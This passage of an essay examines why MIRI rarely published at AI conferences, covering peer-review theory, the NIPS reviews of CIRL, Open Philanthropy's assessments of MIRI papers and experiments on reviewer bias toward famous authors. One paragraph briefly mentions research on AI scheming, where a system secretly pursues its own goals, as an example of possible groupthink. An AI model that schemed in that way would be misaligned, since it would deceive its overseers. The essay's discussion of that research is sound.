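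### Whether career rewards make scientists cautious

MIRI's defence is a specific case of an older argument about science. In a 2019 article in *Synthese*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that changes in how societies organise science have made scientists less likely to look for radical alternatives to current theories. In the early nineteenth century many scientists lived on private means and could pursue whatever theory they liked. Science then became a profession, and after the Second World War it came to depend on public grants that other scientists award. A researcher now needs the approval of established colleagues to get a job, money and publications. Those colleagues may be fair and still prefer projects that build on what they already believe.

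Soares had similarly argued that academics were much better at exploring a problem already stated in precise mathematics than at making a vague problem precise. He compared MIRI's task to that of Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern foundations in the 1930s. Nobody could have asked Kolmogorov for an application before he had worked out what "probability" meant. Soares expected that many more people would work on MIRI's problems once it had formalised them. The comparison with Kolmogorov is too favourable to MIRI, however, because he was a professor who published in the ordinary way.

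In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2021), Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright criticize the system more directly, arguing that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Scientists would post their work when they thought it was ready, and others would judge it afterwards. Results would spread sooner, and reviewers would save the time they now spend on reports. Heesen and Bright conclude that abolishing prepublication review would have good or neutral effects wherever there is enough evidence to judge. The NeurIPS experiment with two committees supports their doubts about how well reviewers tell good papers from bad ones.

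They discuss two difficulties with their proposal, and both matter for MIRI. First, people outside a field use peer review as a guarantee that somebody competent has checked a paper. MIRI's donors, who mostly could not follow the proofs, were in this position. Second, without journals to select papers, readers with too much to choose from may give even more attention to famous authors. That would help someone like Russell and hurt a little-known institute, whose name double-blind review at least hides.

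Heesen and Bright's argument also supports less of MIRI's position than it first appears to. They want to remove the gatekeepers but still have scientists build careers on the credit that colleagues give them for published work, whereas Bourgon saw an advantage in escaping such career rewards.

Those rewards can also encourage variety. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who compete for credit may divide their efforts better than scientists who all back the most likely theory. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. Approach A has a 0.6 chance of success and approach B a 0.2 chance, however many people work on each, and everyone on a successful approach shares the credit equally. If all ten choose A, each expects 0.06 of the credit, while someone who switches to B expects 0.2. Researchers keep switching until eight are on A and two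 are on B, at which point nobody gains by moving. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, this raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 0.6 to 0.68.

So a career-minded academic may have good reason to choose an uncrowded problem like those on MIRI's agenda, but the example assumes that colleagues will recognise and credit a success on approach B. Few machine learning reviewers in 2016 would have known what counted as progress on logical uncertainty. Career rewards spread researchers across the problems their peers already understand, and offer much less for work on problems their peers do not recognise. This seems to be the strongest version of the case for MIRI, and it applies only while a subject is new.

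### Krueger's case for publishing

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, took the opposite side in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He had been urging safety researchers outside universities to write proper papers for machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they gave him three reasons for not doing so: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

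Krueger did not find these reasons good enough. Researchers who talk only to their colleagues miss strangers who might have useful expertise, and people who can't write papers can learn or hire someone who can. He concluded that the researchers lacked an incentive, and suggested that funders should require work that outsiders could read and assess.

Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that unpublished work escapes competition. Anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to the people already in it, and no stranger with more skill or experience comes along to refute their results or overtake them. He said he was not accusing anyone of planning this, but that incentives can affect people's behaviour without their noticing.

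If Krueger is right, the freedom Bourgon valued protects weak research as well as unusual research. But Krueger's conversations were not specifically about MIRI, and MIRI was not hiding from competitors in 2016. It posted its papers and technical reports online and had run seven research workshops since the previous August.

Several commenters on the post thought Krueger's cynical explanation was wrong in general. Newcomers can read forum posts for free and without anyone's permission. An author who publishes only on a forum also risks losing credit, because someone else can write up the idea as a paper and get the citations. One commenter suggested that people exaggerate how much effort publishing takes because writing papers and dealing with reviewers is boring and frustrating. This explains the same behaviour more simply, without assuming that anyone benefits from obscurity.

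### What papers cost and who benefits

Other commenters defended the decision not to publish. One thought that, for some people and projects, preparing work for a machine learning conference would at least halve the amount of research they did, especially if the need for an acceptable paper changed what they chose to study. The commenter expected good ideas to reach the mainstream anyway, because academics who care about AI risk, such as Krueger himself and the researchers at CHAI, were constantly explaining the subject to their colleagues.

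That division of labour would be efficient if academics were willing to do the translating. But professors have their own research problems and students with theses to finish, and turning another group's 130-page manuscript into a conference paper is a lot of work for a modest share of the credit. They are more likely to spread the general concern about AI than to publish a particular theorem about logical uncertainty.

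A commenter who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong thought the forum was a better system than journal review. Journal reviewers discuss a paper in private and take months, while forum readers criticise it in public and almost at once. The speed is an advantage, particularly for catching mistakes. But forum readers choose what to read, so a paper on agent foundations will mostly attract those who already find the subject interesting. A conference assigns reviewers who may think the whole approach is misguided and have to explain why.

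People also disagreed about whether forum posts were easy to understand. A commenter who worked in machine learning often found research on LessWrong harder to follow than academic papers, despite the faults of academic style, and knew others in the field who felt the same. Another had shown forum articles to machine learning researchers. Some of the researchers assumed that journals must have had a reason to reject an author they had never heard of, and others could not tell what the claims meant without mathematics or code.

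One author who wrote for both journals and forums argued that researchers were weighing the wrong things when deciding whether to publish, because most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people. In the earlier example, a paper takes three months of work and has a 0.58 chance of acceptance. Submitting was not worthwhile for the nonprofit researcher, who valued acceptance at one month of work. But if an accepted paper also saves its readers a little over four months of work in total, the expected benefit to everyone matches the three months spent. Deciding not to submit then makes sense for the researcher but is a loss to the field. Universities partly correct this by rewarding authors for publications that mostly benefit others.

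The correction can easily go too far. Academics complain that they or their colleagues split results into too many papers and exaggerate the importance of their results. In another LessWrong discussion, a contributor worried that safety research would develop the same habits, because funders can easily count papers but find it hard to judge progress. The contributor thought the field should not reward papers at all if it could not reward only the useful ones.

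Preprints were a compromise. One commenter had expanded forum material into two preprints, one of them about MIRI's kind of research. This took considerable rewriting, which the commenter thought was clearly worthwhile. MIRI had already released at least a preprint of *Logical Induction*.

Some researchers can also spread their ideas without publishing papers. A commenter who worked on the brain and AI safety had published no peer-reviewed articles on the subject in two years of full-time work, but was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the time writing for journals. Others replied that he was unusually active in approaching people and already had a doctorate. A beginner without a doctorate has fewer credentials to show a sceptical professor.

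### Speed, duplicated work and trust

Since then the argument about publication has spread to all of AI safety, much of which is now done at companies and nonprofits. The 2025 article in Transformer describes a community that built its own training programmes, funders and publishing forums, partly because universities were too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, by then head of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to spend on writing.

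The argument that conferences are too slow fits research on the latest language models better than agent foundations. In 2015 Soares put his 90 per cent range for the arrival of human-level AI at roughly 5 to 80 years, assuming that no global catastrophe came first. A researcher with that range has some reason to hurry, but a result about ideal reasoning does not go out of date when a company releases a new model. MIRI's shortage of writers was a better excuse than the slowness of conferences.

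Insularity has drawbacks that speed does not make up for. Researchers in natural language processing complained to the publication Transformer about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations take place inside a neural network. They said the newcomers did not engage seriously with mainstream venues and so tended to rediscover existing methods. A competent reviewer can often prevent this by pointing to the earlier paper, but only if the author submits the work for review.

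Groupthink is a further danger. The article cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research fifty years ago on language in apes. The paper raises the concern that a small, close-knit group of people who already expect dangerous AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. MIRI's theorems are less vulnerable to this, because an author's hopes don't affect whether a proof is valid. But the judgement that a theorem matters for safety is as vulnerable to groupthink as any experiment.

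Researchers who leave academia still face gatekeepers. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and its moderators do not consider a job in AI alignment sufficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for his own team, told Transformer that hiring people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers. Both practices save time, but a good researcher who knows no one in the field might do better with anonymous reviewers.

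Peer review and formal qualifications also help scientists win public trust, and the safety community gave up some of that benefit by setting up its own system. The magazine has close ties to the people it criticises. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Open Philanthropy funded both CHAI and MIRI, so researchers at a university can depend on the same small circle of donors as those at a nonprofit.

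A group that publishes only preprints no longer looks as odd beside mainstream machine learning as MIRI did in 2016, because researchers of every kind now post them. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference begins. But most small nonprofits still can't rely on strangers to read what they post, the way a well-known laboratory can.

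### MIRI's research after 2018

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private, so outsiders could not judge those results even from preprints. Since the agent foundations team left in 2024, MIRI's research has mainly been on technical governance, such as how countries could check that others are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. That work is mainly for governments, and a NeurIPS paper would do little to reach them.

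## What reviewers said about CIRL and about MIRI's papers

Soares blamed MIRI's thin conference record mainly on its unusual choice of problems. His explanation can be compared with the objections specialists raised in reports from 2016. NIPS accepted CIRL and published four anonymous reviews of it. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of several MIRI papers while deciding how much money to give MIRI, and published most of the reviews.

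### The four reports on CIRL

The NIPS 2016 reviews contain more criticism than praise. All four reviewers said they had read the whole paper and understood it reasonably well.

Reviewer 1 thought the work seemed novel and could be useful where a robot can interact with the person teaching it, but wanted an experiment with real data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had tested their idea only in simulation. In the first half of the game, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random place and acted on what it had inferred about the person's goals. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of goals, the robot did better when the person steered to teach it than when the person collected as much reward as possible.

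The same reviewer asked whether teaching helps in the example of paperclips and staples only because the person and the robot have different abilities. It does, because the robot makes 100 items when it mixes them and only 90 when it doesn't. If the robot could make only two items, like the person, and θ were 0.49, the person would get a reward of 2.04 if both made two staples and 2.00 if both made one of each, so there would be no reason to teach. The grid experiment is a better answer to the reviewer, because there the person and the robot control the same machine and teaching still helps.

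Reviewer 2's opinion was "quite mixed". The reviewer liked having a single framework for inverse reinforcement learning and teaching, but found the proofs "a bit hand wavy" and the theoretical results "quite straightforward". The reviewer also wondered whether teaching did better in the experiment only because the person gives a single demonstration. A person who is only collecting reward goes straight to the best spot on the grid and stays there, so the robot learns little about the second-best spot. Several ordinary demonstrations from different starting points might have taught the robot as much as one demonstration meant to teach.

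Reviewer 3 was the most favourable, calling the model novel and potentially useful in practice. But they did not find the theoretical results particularly deep, and thought the paper's value depended on how realistic and important the model was. They also wanted a motivating example long before page six, where the first one appeared.

Reviewer 4 found the problem interesting but doubted the work's technical quality and novelty. The reviewer also doubted that the assumption of expert demonstration would hold in practice, but seems to have misread the paper on this point, since its main argument is that people have good reason to depart from expert demonstration. Reviewer 4 also disputed two proofs.

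### The disputed proofs

Theorem 1 reduces an assistance game to a planning problem for one agent. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees what the robot sees and, like the robot, does not know the person's preference, θ. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule that covers every possible preference, such as "put out a teacup if you want tea and a mug if you want coffee". The person then applies the rule to their actual preference, which only they know. In their supplement, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the robot can simulate this coordinator. Reviewer 4 thought this contradicted their own definition, because the coordinator's actions include a rule for the person.

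The objection seems mistaken. The robot has the same information as the coordinator, so it can work out which rule the person should be following without making them follow it. The person can do the same calculation. A real person may not follow the rule, though, and that is a real difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that programming both players with an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality".

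Theorem 3 states that in some games a person does better by departing from efficient behaviour. Reviewer 4 questioned whether the proof was mathematically sound, but named no error. The proof is the office-supplies example, and one example is enough because the theorem is only that such games exist. Once the robot has responded, the person ends up with 92 staples, 51 of each item, or 92 paperclips, worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ respectively. Making one of each is therefore best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person who ignored the robot would never have a reason to prefer that choice.

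A stricter reviewer could have found a small gap. A robot that assumes efficient behaviour expects to see one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. This has probability zero, so the usual rules of probability don't tell the robot what to believe if it does see one of each. The gap closes once the person starts teaching, because one of each then has a probability of about 11 per cent. The robot's best responses remain the same.

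Later work at Berkeley treated the reduction as established and greatly reduced the computation it requires. The coordinator has to choose among all the rules that assign the person an action for each value of θ. With three actions and ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the person knows θ to find the best action for each value separately. That leaves ten choices among three actions, and the solution is still optimal.

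This was not an independent check, since Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan were among the co-authors. Hadfield-Menell presented the theory again in his thesis, but that was not an independent check either, because three of the four professors on his committee had co-written CIRL. In 2013, Ashutosh Nayyar and two other control theorists had published a general method for teams with private information. Theorem 1 adapts that method, which is the better reason to trust the theorem.

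### Why NIPS may have accepted CIRL

An area chair could have used these reports to justify accepting or rejecting the paper. One reviewer was broadly favourable, two saw merit but had substantial complaints, and one was against it. NIPS did not publish the scores, the authors' response or the area chair's reasons. The authors could have answered the complaint about Theorem 3 in a few lines, and doing so may have weakened the most negative report.

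Reviewers who saw merit in the paper attributed it to the model. None of them praised the theorems as difficult, and only Reviewer 3 was impressed by the experiment, judging the improvement quite significant. The paper was most likely accepted because the area chair thought a new and understandable problem mattered more than the simplicity of the results. Chance may also have played a part, as it does for many papers with middling scores.

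Russell's name does not seem to have made the reviewers more trusting, since they were most suspicious of the proofs and one rejected a proof that appears to be correct. If it helped at all, it more likely influenced the area chair, who had to choose between conflicting reports and may have guessed who wrote the paper.

### How Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI

Open Philanthropy's assessment took far more work than a conference review. When it announced the grant in 2016, Open Philanthropy explained that MIRI had supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and one was about how a system can reason about itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would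 contribute.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. No outside reviewer saw the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who was responsible for Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and had many conversations with its staff.

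Internal and external reviewers generally found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its external reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Opinions of a fourth paper, Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft on "Optimal Predictors", were very mixed. The advisers also doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

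Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave even that much partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early. In the same year, it gave CHAI a founding grant worth a little over twice as much per year as MIRI's.

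### Supervised and unsupervised students

Open Philanthropy asked its advisers how productive MIRI's researchers had been. It concluded that the reviewed work was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more in the same time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI as a whole. It covers only the papers under review, and Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to use authors' inexperience as one criterion in choosing them. It also leaves out the paper that Soares thought most likely to impress outsiders. That paper is about how players in a game can learn to predict one another, and the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence accepted it that year.

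However, the remark about supervision doesn't depend on the selection, and it supports part of the case for sponsorship. The advisers thought that researchers are more productive with an experienced person in charge. They were discussing the quantity and quality of the research, not how reviewers would treat it. MIRI, by contrast, had decided that a lack of supervision was not holding its researchers back. Neither side had measured the effect, but the advisers knew both academic research and the large AI companies, and they had just read the papers closely.

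### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy published reviews of three of the papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The most common complaint was weak motivation. *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and others, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The program has to behave well on certain endless sequences in which each statement implies the next. One outside reviewer asked, "Why do we care about such sequences?" Another wanted natural examples in which this program gave sensible probabilities and earlier programs didn't. Even one of Open Philanthropy's advisers could not tell from the paper how it related to safety.

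The first reviewer had looked briefly at two or three other MIRI papers and reacted in much the same way. "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities," the reviewer wrote, while warning that this was a hasty judgement. The reviewer was also working on how a reasoner with limited time should estimate probabilities, and called the problem "very interesting", but MIRI's model didn't seem useful for it.

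Reviewers also complained that MIRI ignored efficiency. The number of steps needed by the program in *Inductive Coherence* grows double-exponentially. If stage n took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, the fifth stage would take about 4 billion and the sixth about 18 billion billion. One reviewer of another paper thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a theory about limited computing power.

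In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The best existing definitions of ideal reasoning cannot run on any computer, however fast, so he considered an extremely slow program to be progress.

The third paper, on forecasting when the answers arrive late, received the harshest reviews. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor imagined a forecaster who predicts the results of longer and longer computations, and so waits longer each time to learn whether the prediction was right. If the nth answer takes eⁿ steps to arrive, the forecaster has seen only 13 answers after a million steps. With such delays, no method can be sure of predicting as well as the best of several rival forecasters. The authors proved that a method can still succeed in the long run if one of the rivals always makes the best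 prediction the available evidence allows.

One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer found several gaps in the argument for the main theorem, including places where it treated a random quantity as fixed. This reviewer also thought the paper reinvented an existing framework in unclear notation, and listed relevant work it had missed.

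Soares agreed with nearly everything in the harsher review and admitted that the proof was "a bit lax" and the notation more unusual than necessary. Taylor posted clarifications that filled the gaps, and the authors updated the preprint.

But Soares also thought that one reviewer had missed a central point. The reviewer asked why the paper didn't use the simplest standard method, which weights each forecaster by its record. The paper included an example in which that method fails. In the example, a fair coin toss determines every outcome in a long run, the outcomes are revealed only when the run ends, and each run is longer than the last. After a run of heads, the method gives the most weight to whoever always predicts heads, so it confidently predicts heads for the next run, even though the chance is still one half.

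### What a supervisor could have changed

A supervisor who specialised in this kind of forecasting problem could have prevented many of these complaints from anonymous reviewers. The supervisor would have known the missing papers, insisted on the usual notation and sent the authors back to the gaps in their proof, and might also have told them to explain more prominently why the standard method fails. Hadfield-Menell thanked his advisers for teaching him these skills.

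Better writing would not have answered the other complaints. A search through all possible proofs is slow however it is described, and a guarantee about the infinitely long run is not useful when there is a deadline. One adviser thought *Inductive Coherence* was significantly better written than the average conference paper they reviewed, yet doubted that it mattered. A supervisor could have prevented these complaints only by steering the authors towards a different version of the problem. Russell may have done something similar for CIRL by posing a question about superhuman machines in terms of inverse reinforcement learning.

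The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar shows how much an author with inside knowledge can help. It considers a program that must prove its next version is safe before installing it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot fully prove the safety of a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar designed each version to accept a successor that makes slightly weaker assumptions. A program that must be upgraded three times starts with three levels of assumptions, and each successor has one fewer. They built this scheme in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software.

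The outside reviewer called the result an important milestone and the paper "exceptionally well-written". The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. Kumar had helped develop the earlier work that the paper built on. The reviewer also had reservations, because nobody had yet applied the scheme to a real self-updating program.

The funder's advisers thought less of the paper's value for safety. One considered it about as promising as other safety research. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but less promising than usual, because they expected future AI not to reason mainly by proving theorems. Reviewers for a specialist conference, such as the one on theorem proving that accepted the paper, judge technical quality and not value for safety. Work on agent foundations could therefore be accepted at conferences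 despite doubts about whether it would make AI safer.

### Comparing the two sets of reports

Reviewers of both CIRL and MIRI's papers often complained that the mathematics was easy. But even CIRL's harshest reviewer found cooperative learning between people and robots interesting, while reviewers of MIRI's papers often couldn't see why anyone would want the particular properties the papers proved. This supports Soares's view that the fit between the work and its readers mattered more than the difficulty of the proofs.

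The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because the two sets of reviewers answered different questions. NIPS asked whether a paper deserved a place at a conference, while Open Philanthropy asked how novel, difficult and significant a result was, and how long another researcher would need to match it. CIRL's reviewers might have given equally unflattering answers to that last question, and nobody asked MIRI's reviewers whether they would have accepted the papers.

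MIRI's reviewers could also judge the authors, whereas CIRL's reviewers were not shown the authors' names. The reviewer who mentioned other MIRI papers obviously knew that the paper under review came from MIRI, and praised the institute's "steering committee". MIRI's reputation could have made reviewers harsher or more generous, but it did not prevent Fallenstein and Kumar from getting an enthusiastic report.

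NIPS may have rejected other papers that combined a new model with easy theorems and received reviews much like CIRL's. Without those reviews, nobody can tell whether novelty usually outweighs criticism that the theorems are easy or whether CIRL was accepted by luck.

### MIRI's predictions and its reply

Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions of what the reviewers would think. He stressed that he had not thought hard about the numbers. The table compares his predictions for the outside reviewers with the results. *Inductive Coherence* was then called "Uniform Coherence".

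| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| Forecasting with delayed answers | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative reviews, one finding gaps in the proof |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable review |

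Soares correctly predicted the general lack of enthusiasm and several specific complaints, such as the one about the unfamiliar treatment of forecasting. He was wrong about the best paper. He had not expected reviewers to find serious technical flaws.

The predictions also contain rare evidence about a conference submission. Soares expected *Inductive Coherence* to get reviews like those MIRI had already received from IJCAI. As he paraphrased them, reviewers would find the paper well written and correct, but would be unsure whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it solved or what it was for. MIRI had evidently sent IJCAI some work of this kind. *Inductive Coherence* was still a preprint in 2016, so if it was the paper MIRI had submitted, IJCAI had presumably rejected it. In that case, lack of effort would not explain why no conference had published it, although a student might have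 revised it and submitted it elsewhere.

MIRI (2016) called the published reviews "generally negative" but considered most of the criticisms reasonable. Its main defence was that the two papers by Garrabrant and his co-authors mattered more together than separately. One gave a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The obvious methods for the two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and logical induction came from trying to combine them.

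This account of how the research progressed is plausible, but reviewers who saw one paper at a time could hardly have known it. MIRI conceded that its explanations might have been weak, or that the importance of the results might have been hard to judge from the papers alone. Conference reviewers would have had the same difficulty and less time to resolve it.

Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had argued more broadly that the ideas most useful for safety would have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have come up with those ideas themselves. He saw MIRI's difficult proofs as a sign that it was still confused. If he is right, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI was making progress, so their reports are weak evidence either way.

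Yudkowsky also thought much of the benefit came from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". By that standard, CIRL had done better than MIRI's papers. CIRL's reviewers also thought its theorems were simple, but most understood the problem and could see why someone might work on it.

### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy had expected to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth, but in 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate. It gave two main reasons. It had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an unusually strong endorsement, and it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher.

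The reviewer's reputation mattered a great deal to Open Philanthropy. It noted that the reviewer was interested in AI safety, and that at least one of its close advisers and the machine learning community generally considered them outstanding. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The review helped convince Open Philanthropy, which had been unable to judge the mathematics itself. But because Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, the review could not make agent foundations more respectable among researchers, the way Russell's public support may have for assistance games.

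The research had also improved. Logical induction was a more general result than either of the papers that led to it, and MIRI had now written it up. It is impossible to tell from one favourable review how much it reflects the strength of the result and how much the reviewer's taste, and some of Open Philanthropy's other advisers were still unconvinced. After weighing their opinions, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but it was now more confident that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

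## Whether an author's standing affects acceptance

Open Philanthropy relied on a reviewer's reputation because it could not judge logical induction for itself. A conference reviewer who is unsure about a paper may similarly rely on the author's reputation. Russell's name could have helped CIRL in this way, but only if someone with a say in the decision knew he was an author.

### Who could see the names

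Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) explain in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* that area chairs could see the names of a submission's authors and reviewers, but reviewers could not see the authors' names. The paper reports that the conference accepted 568 of 2,425 submissions, and that each of the 100 area chairs typically handled 20 to 30.

An area chair could act on that knowledge at several points. The chair chose one senior reviewer for each paper and could replace other reviewers who seemed unqualified. Authors' responses had a section that only the chairs could read. The chair and a partner decided together whether to accept each paper, and took only difficult cases to the programme chairs. A chair who admired Russell could therefore have assigned CIRL a sympathetic reviewer or, if the partner agreed, settled the disagreement among its reviewers in its favour.

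The area chairs had the most freedom with papers like CIRL, whose reviewers disagreed. Shah and colleagues found that reviewers' scores changed very little after authors responded. If CIRL's rebuttal was good, it probably did more to persuade the area chairs than the critical reviewers.

It is unclear whether AAAI's area chairs could also see authors' names in 2021, when the conference accepted *Agent Incentives*. If they could, they would have seen that one of the paper's authors was a co-founder of DeepMind.

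Journal editors also see authors' names. *Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing* (Neveu and Neveu, 2025) analysed three decades of papers in 33 *Nature* journals in the physical and life sciences. It found that authors' reputations, including their publishing record and their ties to an editor, were linked to what the journals published. The number of papers by editors' former co-authors also changed when journals adopted a policy on non-financial conflicts of interest, which suggests that those ties had some influence. But good scientists tend to know editors and to have published before, so the link doesn't show how much of their success was due to favouritism. The study also doesn't show how much an author's reputation would influence a pair of NIPS area chairs who have six reports on a paper.

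### What a visible name is worth

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on this question in computer science. The researchers randomly divided reviewers for WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and institutions. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, so both groups judged the same work.

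Reviewers who could see the authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors than reviewers who couldn't. Tomkins and colleagues estimate that having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by 1.63, after allowing for the scores it received from reviewers who couldn't see the names. For a paper that would otherwise have a 25 per cent chance of a favourable review, this would raise the chance to about 35 per cent.

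The table makes the same conversion for the other two effects that were statistically significant.

| What the reviewer could see | Odds multiplier | Chance of success, starting from 25% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous author | 1.63 | 35% | 26–46% |
| A top-50 university | 1.58 | 35% | 27–43% |
| Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 41% | 30–53% |

The intervals are wide, and the figures describe individual reviewers' recommendations rather than final decisions, because the experiment stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers. The effects multiply in the model, so a famous author at a top university would raise the chance from 25 to 46 per cent. The company effect was the largest. DeepMind belonged to Google, so *Agent Incentives* might have gained as much as CIRL if AAAI's reviewers had known where its authors worked.

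Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous if they had published at least three papers at earlier WSDM conferences and at least 100 papers altogether. Only 57 people qualified, most of whom regular reviewers would have heard of but the public would not. By an equivalent standard, Abbeel, a prolific NIPS author, was probably as famous there as Russell. If so, taking Russell's name off CIRL would have removed little of the advantage of having a famous author.

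The experiment has a weakness in how it matched reviewers with papers. Reviewers first said which papers they wanted to read. Those who could see names asked for about 20 on average, compared with 25 in the other group, and preferred papers from leading universities and companies. Some may therefore have received a paper because they already liked the author's work. But both groups read copies without names, so reviewers who had paid no attention to the names on the website could have forgotten them, which would make the measured effect too small. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have questioned the experiment's design and methods.

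In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) report a finance experiment that avoided the problem of reviewers choosing whose work to review. They used a real paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some of those who agreed saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. The paper was not yet online, so reviewers could not look up its authors.

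The main comparison covered 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that mentioned no author. Among them, 23 per cent of those who then saw Smith's name recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw Inoua's. Relative to showing no name, showing Smith's cut the odds of a recommendation to reject by more than two-thirds, and showing Inoua's roughly doubled them.

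Smith's name also raised reviewers' ratings on all six questions about the paper's quality, including whether the data supported its conclusions. Huber and colleagues compare this to the "halo effect" in psychology, in which a good first impression improves people's opinion of everything else. CIRL's reviewers showed no sign of this effect, as they had doubts about the paper's proofs.

The size of the effect in finance is a poor guide to its size at NIPS. A Nobel laureate and a beginner are about as far apart in standing as two authors can be. Each reviewer in the finance study saw at most one of their names, whereas a reviewer who learned who wrote CIRL would have seen a student's name alongside three professors'. The penalty for being unknown may also be smaller in practice. When Huber and colleagues named Inoua in the invitation, the people who agreed to review were milder, and his disadvantage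 relative to anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

Other experiments agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal read an invented study that supposedly came from two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Seeing the names roughly tripled the odds of a favourable verdict. Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to review with or without the authors' names, and authors at the top and bottom institutions did about as well under one system as under the other. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors.

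Showing reviewers the authors' names may also keep newcomers out of a conference. Seeber and Bacchelli (2017), in *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see these names. The conferences differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. If visible names do hinder newcomers, NIPS's double-blind rule should have helped a MIRI researcher who had not published there before.

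### How well blinding hides a name

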